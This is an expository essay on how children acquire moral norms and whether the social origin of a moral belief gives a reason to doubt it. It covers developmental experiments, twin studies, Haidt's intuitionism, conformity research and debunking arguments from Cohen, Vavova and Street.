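Toddlers pick up rules very quickly. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game with right and wrong moves. When a puppet joined in and made a wrong move, the children often objected, criticized the puppet or showed it how to play. They did this less when the puppet made the same move in a setting where it was not a mistake. The three-year-olds spoke more explicitly about how one has to play, while the two-year-olds mostly tried to stop the puppet.

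These children had learned from an adult that there was a right way to play. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and three colleagues showed that three-year-olds can infer a norm without being taught one. An adult did something simple and pointless with an unfamiliar object, without naming the action, teaching it or saying that it was the proper thing to do. When a puppet did something else with the object, many children protested, because they had concluded from seeing one person act once that everyone ought to do the same.

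This supports an unusual kind of social learning, since the children inferred a rule that nobody had taught them and that did not exist. They seem to expect other people's behaviour to follow rules, which fits Stich and Sripada's view that children have an innate mechanism for acquiring norms. It also shows how a convention can take hold without anyone choosing it, and why a small child may treat a family habit as a binding rule.

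In a 2012 study, however, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello compared how three-year-olds responded to a puppet from their own group and to an outsider. The children enforced the rules of a game only on the insider, but they protested equally when either puppet harmed someone. So by three, children apply rules about harm more widely than rules about games, in what they do as well as in what they say to interviewers.

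### Learning from what nobody gets scolded for

Some nativists, including John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer, argue from a comparison between morality and grammar rather than from studies of babies. Children speak grammatically though nobody explains grammar to them, and Noam Chomsky concluded that much of it must be innate. Similarly, people commonly think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, yet parents hardly ever mention this distinction. These nativists infer that it may be innate too.

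Shaun Nichols and several colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that a child could learn how much a rule forbids from the pattern of examples. Suppose a girl has seen three children scolded for putting toys on the stairs. The rule might be narrow and forbid only putting a toy there, or wide and also forbid leaving a toy that someone else put there. Suppose also that children put toys on the stairs about as often as they walk past toys that others have left. Under the wide rule, each scolding had a one in two chance of being for putting, so three in a row had a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Under the narrow rule, all three were bound to be for putting, so the examples are eight times as likely if the rule is narrow. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be 8/9, or about 89%, sure that the rule is narrow.

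In their experiments, adults who read about a single breach of an invented rule concluded that the rule was narrow. One example only makes the narrow rule twice as likely, which does not justify that much confidence, so people must start with a bias towards rules about doing. A nativist would say that the bias is innate, but Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols found in 2017 that they could change it. Participants who had first learned three invented rules against *allowing* something were more likely to read a new rule in the same way. People might acquire the usual bias by growing up among rules that are mostly about doing.

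This would also explain why rural Mayans in Chiapas judged harming no worse than letting the same harm happen. But the participants in the experiments were adults, with a lifetime of experience with rules. The experiments show that the distinction can be learned from ordinary evidence, which weakens the nativist's argument, but they leave open whether children actually learn it this way.

### What mothers react to

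Dahl has recorded families at home to study the evidence that children get. In a 2014 study, he and his colleagues compared how mothers spoke when a small child hurt someone, put himself in danger or caused inconvenience, such as by making a mess. Mothers sounded angrier after harm to others and more frightened when the child was at risk. They were more likely to sound playful or comforting when he had only caused inconvenience.

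Parents use different tones of voice for different kinds of misdeeds long before a child can answer Turiel's questions about rules and permission. A social learning theorist can say that children learn the moral/conventional distinction from these differences in tone.

A constructivist can reply that when a child hits her brother, she hears his crying as well as her mother's anger. She may learn from the crying, while her mother's voice may only draw her attention to it. Observation at home cannot easily separate the two influences, because mothers who see a child hurt someone nearly always react. It would help to compare families or societies where adults respond to hitting and to spilled milk in the same tone, to see whether their children distinguish hitting from spilling later or not at all.

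The findings about disgusting or irreverent acts support social learning theory. Poorer children in Recife thought that harmless acts such as cleaning with an old flag were wrong in every country. Nobody is visibly hurt when someone cuts up a flag, so these children must have learned from other people that it matters.

### Sharing sweets in different societies

Fairness is a good test of all three theories because researchers can measure it by offering children sweets rather than relying on what they say. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other, and one decided whether to accept the experimenter's division of some sweets. If she refused, neither child got anything.

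| Division | Child who decides | Other child | Where children came to refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets less | 1 | 4 | All seven societies, by middle childhood |
| She gets more | 4 | 1 | Canada, Uganda and the United States, and only among older children |

A child who refuses the first division gives up one sweet and deprives the other child of four. The refusal may express a sense of fairness, but a merely envious child would do the same. A child who refuses the second division gives up four sweets, which envy cannot explain. The first kind of refusal, which looks less like morality, appeared everywhere. The second kind is hard to explain without a principle, or at least a wish to seem fair, and it came later and in some places did not appear during childhood at all.

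In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020), Bailey House and colleagues investigated why prosocial behaviour differs between societies. They studied children and adults in eight societies, ranging from city dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix to Hadza foragers in Tanzania. How readily adults gave something up for another person depended on what others in their society considered right. The researchers also gave children new information about which choice was right. In all eight societies, children became more responsive to such information in much the same way as they grew up. Their sharing began to differ between societies in middle childhood, as this responsiveness was growing.

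On this account, children everywhere develop a similar readiness to follow norms, and this readiness leads them to differ because the norms around them differ. The account is compatible with nativism about the readiness and with social learning theory about the norms.

Children's principles of sharing vary between societies, as does their generosity. Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Tomasello (2015) asked children to divide what two of them had earned together when one had contributed more. German children divided it in proportion to the work. Among the Samburu, Kenyan herders whose elders hold authority, children did not take the work into account at all. Children in a Namibian community that partly lives by hunting and gathering mostly divided it equally, and gave only a little weight to the work.

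Several laboratories have found that infants look longer when someone hands things out unequally, as if they had expected equal shares. If these results hold up, children may begin with an expectation of equality that their societies later teach them to apply, qualify or override. But infants could expect equal shares without thinking that people *should* share equally, and few researchers have tested for this expectation outside rich countries.

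### Twins

Twin studies examine differences between adults. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in one household. Suppose that identical twins' opinions on some issue correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Researchers using the simplest method double the gap and attribute 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 of the variation to genes. They attribute the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation to shared upbringing, and the other 0.4 of the variation to measurement error and everything that makes identical twins differ.

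John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) analysed American twins' answers to 28 questions on issues such as the death penalty, divorce and school prayer. On average, genes accounted for about a third of the variation and shared upbringing for about a sixth. The rest, roughly half, came from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error.

Studies disagree about how heritable specifically moral attitudes are. Most have used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, Haidt's theory that morality grows out of several innate concerns. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that people's scores were heritable, and the same people's scores changed a good deal over time. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2023) used data on 2,020 people and a statistical model that groups related concerns together. They estimated a heritability of 49% for concern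 with harm and fairness, and 66% for concern with loyalty, authority and purity.

Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no genetic influence on political attitudes before early adulthood. The influence of shared upbringing grew through adolescence, and a sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home. Perhaps teenagers mostly hold their family's opinions and later move towards opinions that suit their temperament.

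These estimates depend on the assumption that parents and friends do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their opinions. If they do, the estimates overstate the influence of genes. People also tend to marry those who agree with them, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes and leads it to understate that influence.

The more serious limit is that the numbers describe only why people in one population differ from each other. Nearly everyone has two legs because of genes, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. Similarly, a twin study would not detect an innate aversion to cruelty that everyone had. Society could also have a large influence on morality even if the figure for shared upbringing is low. Twins in Minnesota and their neighbours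 all grow up in a country where no one thinks it a sin for a widow to eat fish, and what they all learned explains none of the differences between them. A twin study that covered both Minnesota and Bhubaneswar would produce quite different numbers.

### Comparing the three theories

Strong nativism, the view that babies are born already judging helpers and hinderers, has lost ground since ManyBabies 4, but a more modest version has not. Children in very different places respond to others' distress, come to object when they get less than someone else, and grow more responsive to norms at similar ages. Something in human nature probably explains this. But children disposed to learn whatever rules they find can learn terrible ones, so what is most clearly innate seems to be that disposition rather than any particular morality.

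Social learning explains the divergence better than its rivals. Children in Berlin and Hadza children begin to share differently at the age when they start paying more attention to what others think is right, and no one attributes the Samburu's disregard of merit to genes. Social learning explains the rules about harm less well. Three-year-olds protest when outsiders harm someone but let outsiders play games their own way, and it is not clear that anyone teaches them this distinction. The mothers' angry voices may be enough to explain it, but nobody has shown that they are.

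Developmental constructivists can explain that difference easily, since a child can see the harm whoever causes it. They have trouble explaining what a child could not work out by watching. The three-year-olds who invented a norm from one pointless action were not reflecting on anyone's welfare. A child can notice that it hurts to be pushed off a swing, but reflecting on her own experience does not seem to tell her whether someone who worked harder should get more. Children in Germany and Kenya gave different answers to that question.

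A combination therefore fits the evidence best. Children start with an inherited concern for others and a readiness to follow norms, they see for themselves that some acts hurt, and their society teaches them most of the rest. How much teaching they need surely varies with the rule. They need little to learn that hitting is wrong, more to learn to share fairly, and a great deal to learn what a widow may eat.

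Constructivists have another advantage in explaining what happens after a child has learned the local rules. Dahl and Srinivasan point out that nativists and those who study how parents pass on values have seldom tried to explain why each generation rejects some of the morality of the one before. If children only developed what was innate or copied what they heard, it would be hard to see how they could come to disagree with their parents about right and wrong.

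## Can people reason their way out of their society's moral views?

When young people reject some of their parents' moral views, they may have reasoned their way to different ones or just picked them up from friends. Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel all treated reasoning as central to moral development. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

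### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of liking or disliking, and without the person being aware of having taken any steps to reach it. Reasoning, by contrast, is conscious, takes effort and proceeds in steps. Haidt thinks a person with a moral question is more like a lawyer who already has a client to defend than a judge who weighs the evidence before reaching a verdict, which is how earlier psychologists had mostly pictured her.

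His model contains six processes. Suppose that Mira, who lives in Bhubaneswar, sees a widow eating fish and tells her friend Lata about it.

| Process | Example |
|---|---|
| Intuitive judgment | Mira feels at once that the widow is doing wrong |
| Reasoning after the fact | Mira looks for reasons to support her verdict |
| Reasoned persuasion | Mira's reasons lead Lata to see the meal differently and to feel that it is wrong |
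| Social persuasion | Lata agrees simply because Mira is her friend |
| Reasoned judgment | Mira argues herself out of her first reaction |
| Private reflection | Mira imagines being the widow, and a new intuition competes with the first |

Haidt thinks people rarely override their own moral intuitions by reasoning or change them through private reflection, except perhaps philosophers. In his model, reasoning mostly changes other people's minds, by getting them to feel differently.

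Haidt thinks intuitions are partly innate, and that culture strengthens some and weakens others, much as babies get worse at telling apart speech sounds their own language doesn't use. In Orissa, the state that includes Bhubaneswar, children learn when to take off their shoes, which rooms are pure, and whose feet to touch with their heads. When they later hear about sacredness and pollution, he says, these ideas seem self-evident. An American visitor can memorize the same rules without feeling their force.

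Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. In one experiment on morality, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt told participants under hypnosis that they would feel disgust on reading a certain ordinary word, such as "often". The participants then judged characters in short stories more harshly when the story contained that word. But in 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments that induced disgust in various ways, and found that it made moral judgments harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The effect disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Because the disgust in these experiments was unrelated to the act being judged, they do not show that people's feelings about the act itself matter as little.

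It is also hard to tell whether a reason came before or after a judgment. In their 1991 study, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally did not. They concluded that factual beliefs influence moral judgments. Haidt replied that people who already feel that abortion is wrong may adopt the belief about conception to justify the feeling. Researchers cannot determine who is right from interviews that record both opinions at the same time.

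### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it, and keep it as a secret, which makes them feel closer. In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 31 University of Virginia students about this and other cases. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning the siblings, the interviewer argued against it, for example by pointing out that they had used contraception. At first 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still insisted it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

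Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that such students did have a reason, namely that they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the idea that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the idea that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the idea that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

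The researchers then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the interviewer argue that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to those who had contradicted themselves, most said that they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would come of it. Some had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address, such as that the siblings *could* have hurt each other. People condemn drunk driving for a similar reason, even when the driver gets home safely.

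In a third study, the researchers looked for students who really had no reason to disapprove. Only 14 of 53 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. When interviewed, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth kept his position without resolving the inconsistency.

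Royzman and colleagues therefore estimated that dumbfounding affects about 2% of people, or 1 in 53. But 39 of the 53 had some reason to disapprove, so only 14 could have been dumbfounded. One case among 14 is too few to show how common dumbfounding is among people who lack reasons. The students also answered the questions about harm four weeks after giving their verdicts, so some may have come to believe in the harm because they already condemned the act. Royzman and his colleagues accept this possibility but reply that people who sincerely expect harm have a reason, however they came by it. This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot defend their judgments, but it leaves open whether the reasons caused the judgments, which is Haidt's main question.

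Haidt and Björklund later reported that distracting people with a task made more of them dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. *Moral Dumbfounding* cites a 2023 study by Cillian McHugh and colleagues as further evidence of this effect. If the effect is real, people need more attention to explain a moral judgment than to make one, as Haidt would expect. Barrett's 2026 encyclopedia article *Morality* still cites dumbfounding as evidence that at least some moral judgments do not involve conscious reflection.

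### Group pressure

Haidt's model also predicts that other people's verdicts will influence ours even if they give no reasons. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins used the same method with twelve moral dilemmas, as Alshaalan (2022) describes. Some participants answered alone, and others in a group with three actors who gave unusual answers. Participants in the groups were less accepting of acts that people usually permit, and more accepting of acts that people usually condemn, than those who answered alone.

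Paruzel-Czachura (2024) tested the effect over Zoom with 120 adults in Poland. Participants answered either alone or after four actors, who all gave the less popular answer on eight of the dilemmas. The table shows four of those eight.

| Proposed act | Actors' answer | Accepted by people alone | Accepted by people in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a healthy patient to save five others with his organs | Yes | 0% | 15% |
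| Stopping a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two patients serious nausea | Yes | 5% | 23% |
| Breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb | No | 78% | 62% |
| Shooting a dying submariner so that the others have enough air | No | 68% | 57% |

On all eight dilemmas, answers shifted towards the actors' view, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Four of the shifts were statistically significant, including the first three in the table. So perhaps one person in seven went along with the group. That is a smaller share than in Asch's experiment, although the questions were harder.

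A group's influence on people's judgments seems to depend on the kind of rule they are judging. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, asked people to rate breaches of moral rules, social conventions and rules of decency. As Alshaalan explains, participants rated the breaches alone, then again about two weeks later with three actors whose ratings were more extreme than usual. Face to face, participants conformed on all three kinds of rule, but significantly less on moral ones. When they sat at computers and could not see the others, conformity did not differ between the kinds of rule.

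Children show a similar pattern. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked 132 preschoolers, nearly four years old on average, to judge moral and conventional events and to compare lines. The children answered alone and then again after watching two peers give consistently wrong answers. They conformed on all three tasks, but most strongly on the conventional one. Ileana Enesco and colleagues showed preschoolers in China and Spain a video of three teachers who agreed about a story. The children accepted the teachers' opinion more often when it was unclear whether a character had pushed another on purpose than when the act was plainly wrong. The Chinese children also followed the teachers more than the Spanish children.

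These differences make sense if people treat conventions as up to the group. If everyone else finds pyjamas acceptable at school, that is good evidence that they are acceptable there, but everyone else finding hitting acceptable would not be good evidence that it is. People in some places may draw this distinction less sharply, however. Alshaalan had people in Britain and Kuwait judge such cases alone and later in a group communicating by computer. The 50 British participants conformed on decency and somewhat less on moral matters, while the 164 Kuwaitis conformed on all three kinds of rule.

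Experiments like these do not always show that anyone's opinion has changed. Hennig and Rebholz note in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that one influential study measured judgments only after the group had influenced them. People who answer aloud may also repeat the group's view without believing it. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues told supporters of gay rights that their group either agreed or disagreed with them, then asked what they would be willing to do for the cause. In private, the group's opinion influenced those with weak moral convictions but not those with strong ones.

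### Criticism from within

People sometimes judge their society's rules unfair even while obeying them, which would be surprising if they simply absorbed its morality. In a 1994 study, Cecilia Wainryb and Elliot Turiel interviewed Jewish and Druze adolescents and adults about family conflicts, such as a husband objecting to something his wife wanted to do. The Druze are a religious community whose villages in Israel gave husbands and fathers a great deal of authority. They were more likely than the Jewish participants to say that men could decide for themselves and that wives and daughters should obey. But the reason Druze women often gave for obeying was that a husband might divorce a disobedient wife or be violent towards her, and most of them judged the men's demands unfair.

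Druze men and women would have seemed to agree if researchers had asked only whether wives should obey. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who lived among Bedouin in Egypt, likewise described women who accepted the separation of the sexes but used the privacy it gave them to resist marriages that men had arranged. People also criticize political arrangements in this way. In 2007 Charles Helwig and colleagues reported that adolescents in mainland China, like those in Canada, thought democratic government fairer than undemocratic government, citing representation and majority rule.

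These findings count against the idea that people simply adopt their culture's moral views, but less clearly against Haidt. A woman may feel that a rule is unfair because she suffers under it, without having reasoned about it. Critics may also have learned some of their standards from outside their society, since Druze villagers have Jewish neighbours and Chinese students read foreign books. The studies do show that a society's official morality is a poor guide to what its members think, especially those with little power.

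### Do arguments change minds?

In an experiment published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether arguments change what people do, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half the students read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other half did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among larger purchases, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

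The same team repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom studied the article on meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students whose receipts the team could examine, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases. It did not fall among students who had not taken the classes. Half the students had also watched a film with footage of factory farms, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. So the article and discussion seem to have been enough to persuade people without disturbing pictures. It is less clear that the argument itself persuaded them, because their classmates and teachers may also have influenced them through what Haidt calls social persuasion.

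Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene separated them better in a 2012 experiment using the story of Julie and Mark. They gave participants either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Participants who had to think for two minutes before answering were more accepting after the strong argument than after the weak one, but those who answered at once were not. Alshaalan also describes an online experiment in which people were more likely to adopt others' verdicts when these came with rational justifications than with emotional ones. Both results suggest that people respond to the quality of a reason, at least when it comes from someone else.

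Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) studied whether arguments could explain changes in moral opinion across the United States. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm and fairness, but conservatives care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity. An argument that a law treats gay couples unfairly can therefore move people on both sides, while an argument that gay relationships are impure will mostly move conservatives. The researchers predicted that opinion would shift towards whichever position had the better arguments from harm and fairness, and would shift faster the bigger its advantage. Their predictions were highly accurate for both liberals and conservatives when tested on 74 moral issues using 44 years of polls.

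However, the ratings of which arguments support which positions came from people who had already lived through much of the change, and a position may come to seem fair partly because it has prevailed. The polls also do not record which arguments people heard, so the study is better evidence of the direction of change than of how any particular person changed her mind.

### What critics start from

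An argument has to start from something its audience already accepts. James Rachels's article, which Schwitzgebel's students read, starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. It adds that factory farms cause animals a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. Few students would reject the principle, but many had probably never applied it to eating meat. Someone who did not care about pain at all would have no reason to be moved, as Hume pointed out.

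This limits reasoning less than it may seem, because a society's morality usually contains principles that conflict with some of its rules. Haidt cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as an example of reasoned persuasion, and says it worked through metaphors and images more than logic. But one of those metaphors contains an argument. King compared the Declaration of Independence to a promissory note, a written promise to pay, that the United States had failed to honour for its Black citizens. His listeners could see that the promise covered everyone and that the country had not kept it. The metaphor made this vivid, but it also followed from what they already believed.

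Whether King rejected his society's morality or developed it depends on what that morality included. If it consisted of the rules that people enforced, he rejected an important part of it, since segregation was the law in much of the South. If it also included the principle that all men are created equal, he was asking his society to live up to its own morality. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) that much of the best social criticism appeals to a society's own principles in this way. Relativists can account for a critic who does this, as they can for the abolitionist of 1850.

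Ambedkar, who led the crowd to the water tank at Mahad, is a harder case. Later in 1927 he and his followers publicly burned the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient text that sets out the duties of the castes. He came to believe that Hinduism could not give up caste without giving up the authority of its scriptures, and in 1956 he became a Buddhist along with several hundred thousand followers. He said he had taken his ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution. So he rejected the morality that most of his neighbours lived by, but he drew on another Indian tradition and his followers' experience of humiliation to do it.

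People can also change their starting points one at a time. A student who gives up meat because she already thought it wrong to hurt dogs may later doubt other assumptions, such as the idea that only human beings have rights. She relies on some of her society's values at every step, but after enough steps she may hold a morality that most of its members would reject.

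## Does the social origin of a moral belief give a reason to doubt it?

Even someone who has come to reject much of her society's morality through argument got her first premises from it. A critic can therefore tell her, as he can anyone, "You only believe that because you were raised here." If she says that slavery is wrong, he can add that she would probably have accepted it if she had grown up in ancient Athens.

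One might argue that doubting a moral belief because of its social origin is a fallacy, since a belief can be true wherever it came from. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, points out that many people believe Pythagoras's theorem, or that smoking causes cancer, only because someone taught them. They could not produce the proof or the medical evidence, but their beliefs are still rational because other people can.

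Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief matters. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines learning that she believes Portland is the capital of Maine only because she was hypnotized. Hypnosis has nothing to do with geography, but she should now doubt the belief, just as she should if she read in an atlas that the capital is Augusta. Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that this view would also let us ignore the discovery that a belief came from hypnosis.

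So the critic cannot show that slavery is acceptable by describing anyone's childhood, but he may be able to show that a woman has less reason to condemn it than she thought. He would have to argue that her upbringing would have taught her that slavery is wrong whether or not it was, and that she has no other good grounds for believing it. The same argument would fail against Pythagoras's theorem, because if the theorem were false, mathematicians would have noticed and schools would have stopped teaching it.

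### Four kinds of upbringing

Probabilities make the critic's argument more exact. Suppose a woman would give a moral claim a probability of 0.5 if she set aside her own belief in it. How much should the fact that she grew up believing it raise that probability?

Imagine 1,000 such claims, half of them true. If her upbringing gives her a 0.9 chance of believing a claim whether or not it is true, she will believe about 450 true ones and 450 false ones. Her believing a claim is then no evidence for it, and the probability that it is true stays at 0.5. If the chance is 0.9 for true claims but only 0.6 for false ones, she will believe about 450 true claims and 300 false ones. Of her 750 beliefs, 450 are true, so the probability rises to 0.6.

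| Upbringing | Chance of believing a true claim | Chance of believing a false claim | Probability that a belief is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected with the truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Slightly connected with it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Closely connected, as with geometry | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Biased towards falsehood | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the first row, learning where a belief came from removes one reason for it but gives no reason against it. The origin counts against the belief only in the last row. A planter's son may be in this position, because the adults who taught him that slaves were less than human had an interest in his believing it. Political movements have often argued this way. Scientific American's *Genealogical Anxiety* quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who thinks such arguments were crucial to workers', anticolonial and feminist movements.

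The figures need some care when we apply them to morality, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it may make no sense to ask what parents would have taught if cruelty had been fine. But a pupil who does not know whether 1,009 is prime can still ask how likely her teacher would be to call it prime if it were, and if it were not, although one of these cases is impossible. The probabilities describe her uncertainty, and they can describe ours about morality.

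The dispute about social origins is largely about which row morality belongs in. Boyd would put many moral beliefs in the second or even the third row, because he thinks societies learned from seeing what slavery and democracy did to people. Mackie would have put them in the first row.

### Oxford and Harvard

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher from a communist family in Montreal, described facing this problem himself in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because moving to Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he learned to divide truths into analytic ones, which are true just because of what words mean, like "All bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. In his second year he read an article by Willard Van Orman Quine, of Harvard, who denied that the distinction exists. Cohen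 worked hard on Quine's arguments and concluded they were not good.

He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine. He could not believe this was an accident, and inferred that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

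Cohen had the same worry about his egalitarian politics. He imagined finding an identical twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and was quite relaxed about a limited amount of inequality. Even if the twin had no argument that Cohen had not already heard, Cohen's confidence would be shaken, because he could find no relevant difference between them except their upbringing. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round is in a better position, because he can say that his evidence is overwhelming and that flat-earthers have nothing comparable.

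Cohen put his worry into an argument with three premises. First, it is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you have no good reason to prefer it. Second, you have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Third, many people, if they are honest, can see that their grounds for the beliefs they were raised with are no better than those of people raised with different ones. It seems to follow that their beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure this conclusion was right, since we do not normally think all such people are irrational, but he did not find it easy to say what was wrong with the argument.

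One possible answer is that people usually know the best case for their own side. A Catholic may be right that most attacks on Catholicism are superficial. But as Cohen points out, a Presbyterian can say the same about attacks on Presbyterianism, and the Catholic has no reason to think the Presbyterian case, which she has not heard, is any shallower than her own. The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested that Cohen was asking too much of rational people. Two friends can disagree about how good a play is and admit that their reasons are not conclusive without being irrational. Cohen replied that it depends on how they explain the disagreement. They can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks himself the better judge of plays, but it is odd for them to persist if both attribute the disagreement to their different backgrounds.

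### The cause or the disagreement?

Cohen's story contains both a cause of his belief, his having gone to Oxford, and a disagreement with people who went to Harvard. Philosophers have argued over which of the two should have worried him. Disagreement can be a reason for doubt even when we know nothing about its causes. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different answers, both should become less confident in their own answer.

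White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that the problem is entirely one of disagreement. He imagines a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would have sided with Quine. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the worry would be about what other competent people would conclude. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also holds that disagreement is what matters, and tries to explain the cases in which nobody actually disagrees. Sometimes disagreement is missing only by chance. If a tyrant killed everyone who opposed slavery, the survivors' agreement would not be evidence that slavery was acceptable.

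Vavova thinks that the cause of a belief can by itself give a reason to doubt it. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that led them to misread the data. You should become less confident, because there is an even chance that you misread it. You can't reply that pets do help, that you believe they help, and that you must therefore be in the half that saw no images. The reason for doubt doesn't depend on disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population into a belief, everyone would share it and still have reason to doubt it.

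Her view seems better suited to morality, where some of the most worrying influences may be the ones that everybody shares. Nearly all societies have given animals' interests very little weight, and people everywhere have benefited from eating animals and using them for work. If that is a reason to suspect our views about animals, it is a reason even if no society disagrees with them.

### How much do we have to set aside?

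Someone who asks whether her upbringing misled her about slavery should not simply consult her belief that slavery is wrong. But if she also had to set aside everything else she learned as a child, she would have nothing left to judge with. Vavova therefore distinguishes two rules. Under the weaker rule, which Vavova accepts, we should become less confident in a belief if we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. Under the stronger rule, we should become less confident unless we have good independent reason to think we are *not* mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it.

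The stronger rule leads to scepticism about almost everything. For example, nobody can show that human senses are reliable without relying on some of them. White concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to trust our own reasoning without independent support for it. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, because it would also allow the bad reply about the pets. She thinks the weaker rule avoids scepticism without that concession, because it applies only when we have evidence that we are probably wrong, not when we merely might be.

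Under the weaker rule, Cohen probably should worry. He thought that the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, yet one of them must have been misleading its students on this question, and it might have been his. If he had known that Quine was very charismatic and that the Oxford philosophers were dull, he could have suspected that Quine's charisma had swayed the Harvard students, and kept his own belief.

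The rule gives different results for different moral beliefs. An American who thinks a widow in Bhubaneswar may eat fish can set this opinion aside and still have reason to think the meal will not make the spirit of the widow's dead husband suffer. That gives the American an independent reason to trust her own upbringing on the matter. An abolitionist can point out that slaveholders profited from what they taught their children. But suppose someone puts individual freedom ahead of family duty and learns that equally thoughtful people in another society rank them the other way. She may find no independent sign that those people are the ones who went wrong. Like Cohen, she should probably be less sure. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, adds that in doubtful cases the discovery may be a reason to investigate further rather than to give up the belief. She might,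 for instance, spend time among people who have the other ranking.

### The Darwinian dilemma

A critic can also challenge all of a person's moral beliefs at once by tracing them to a cause common to every society. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from nearly universal judgments, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to treat well those who have treated us well. She then imagines creatures who judge the opposite, and think that kindness is a reason to do harm and that altruists deserve punishment. Such creatures would leave few descendants. She concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.

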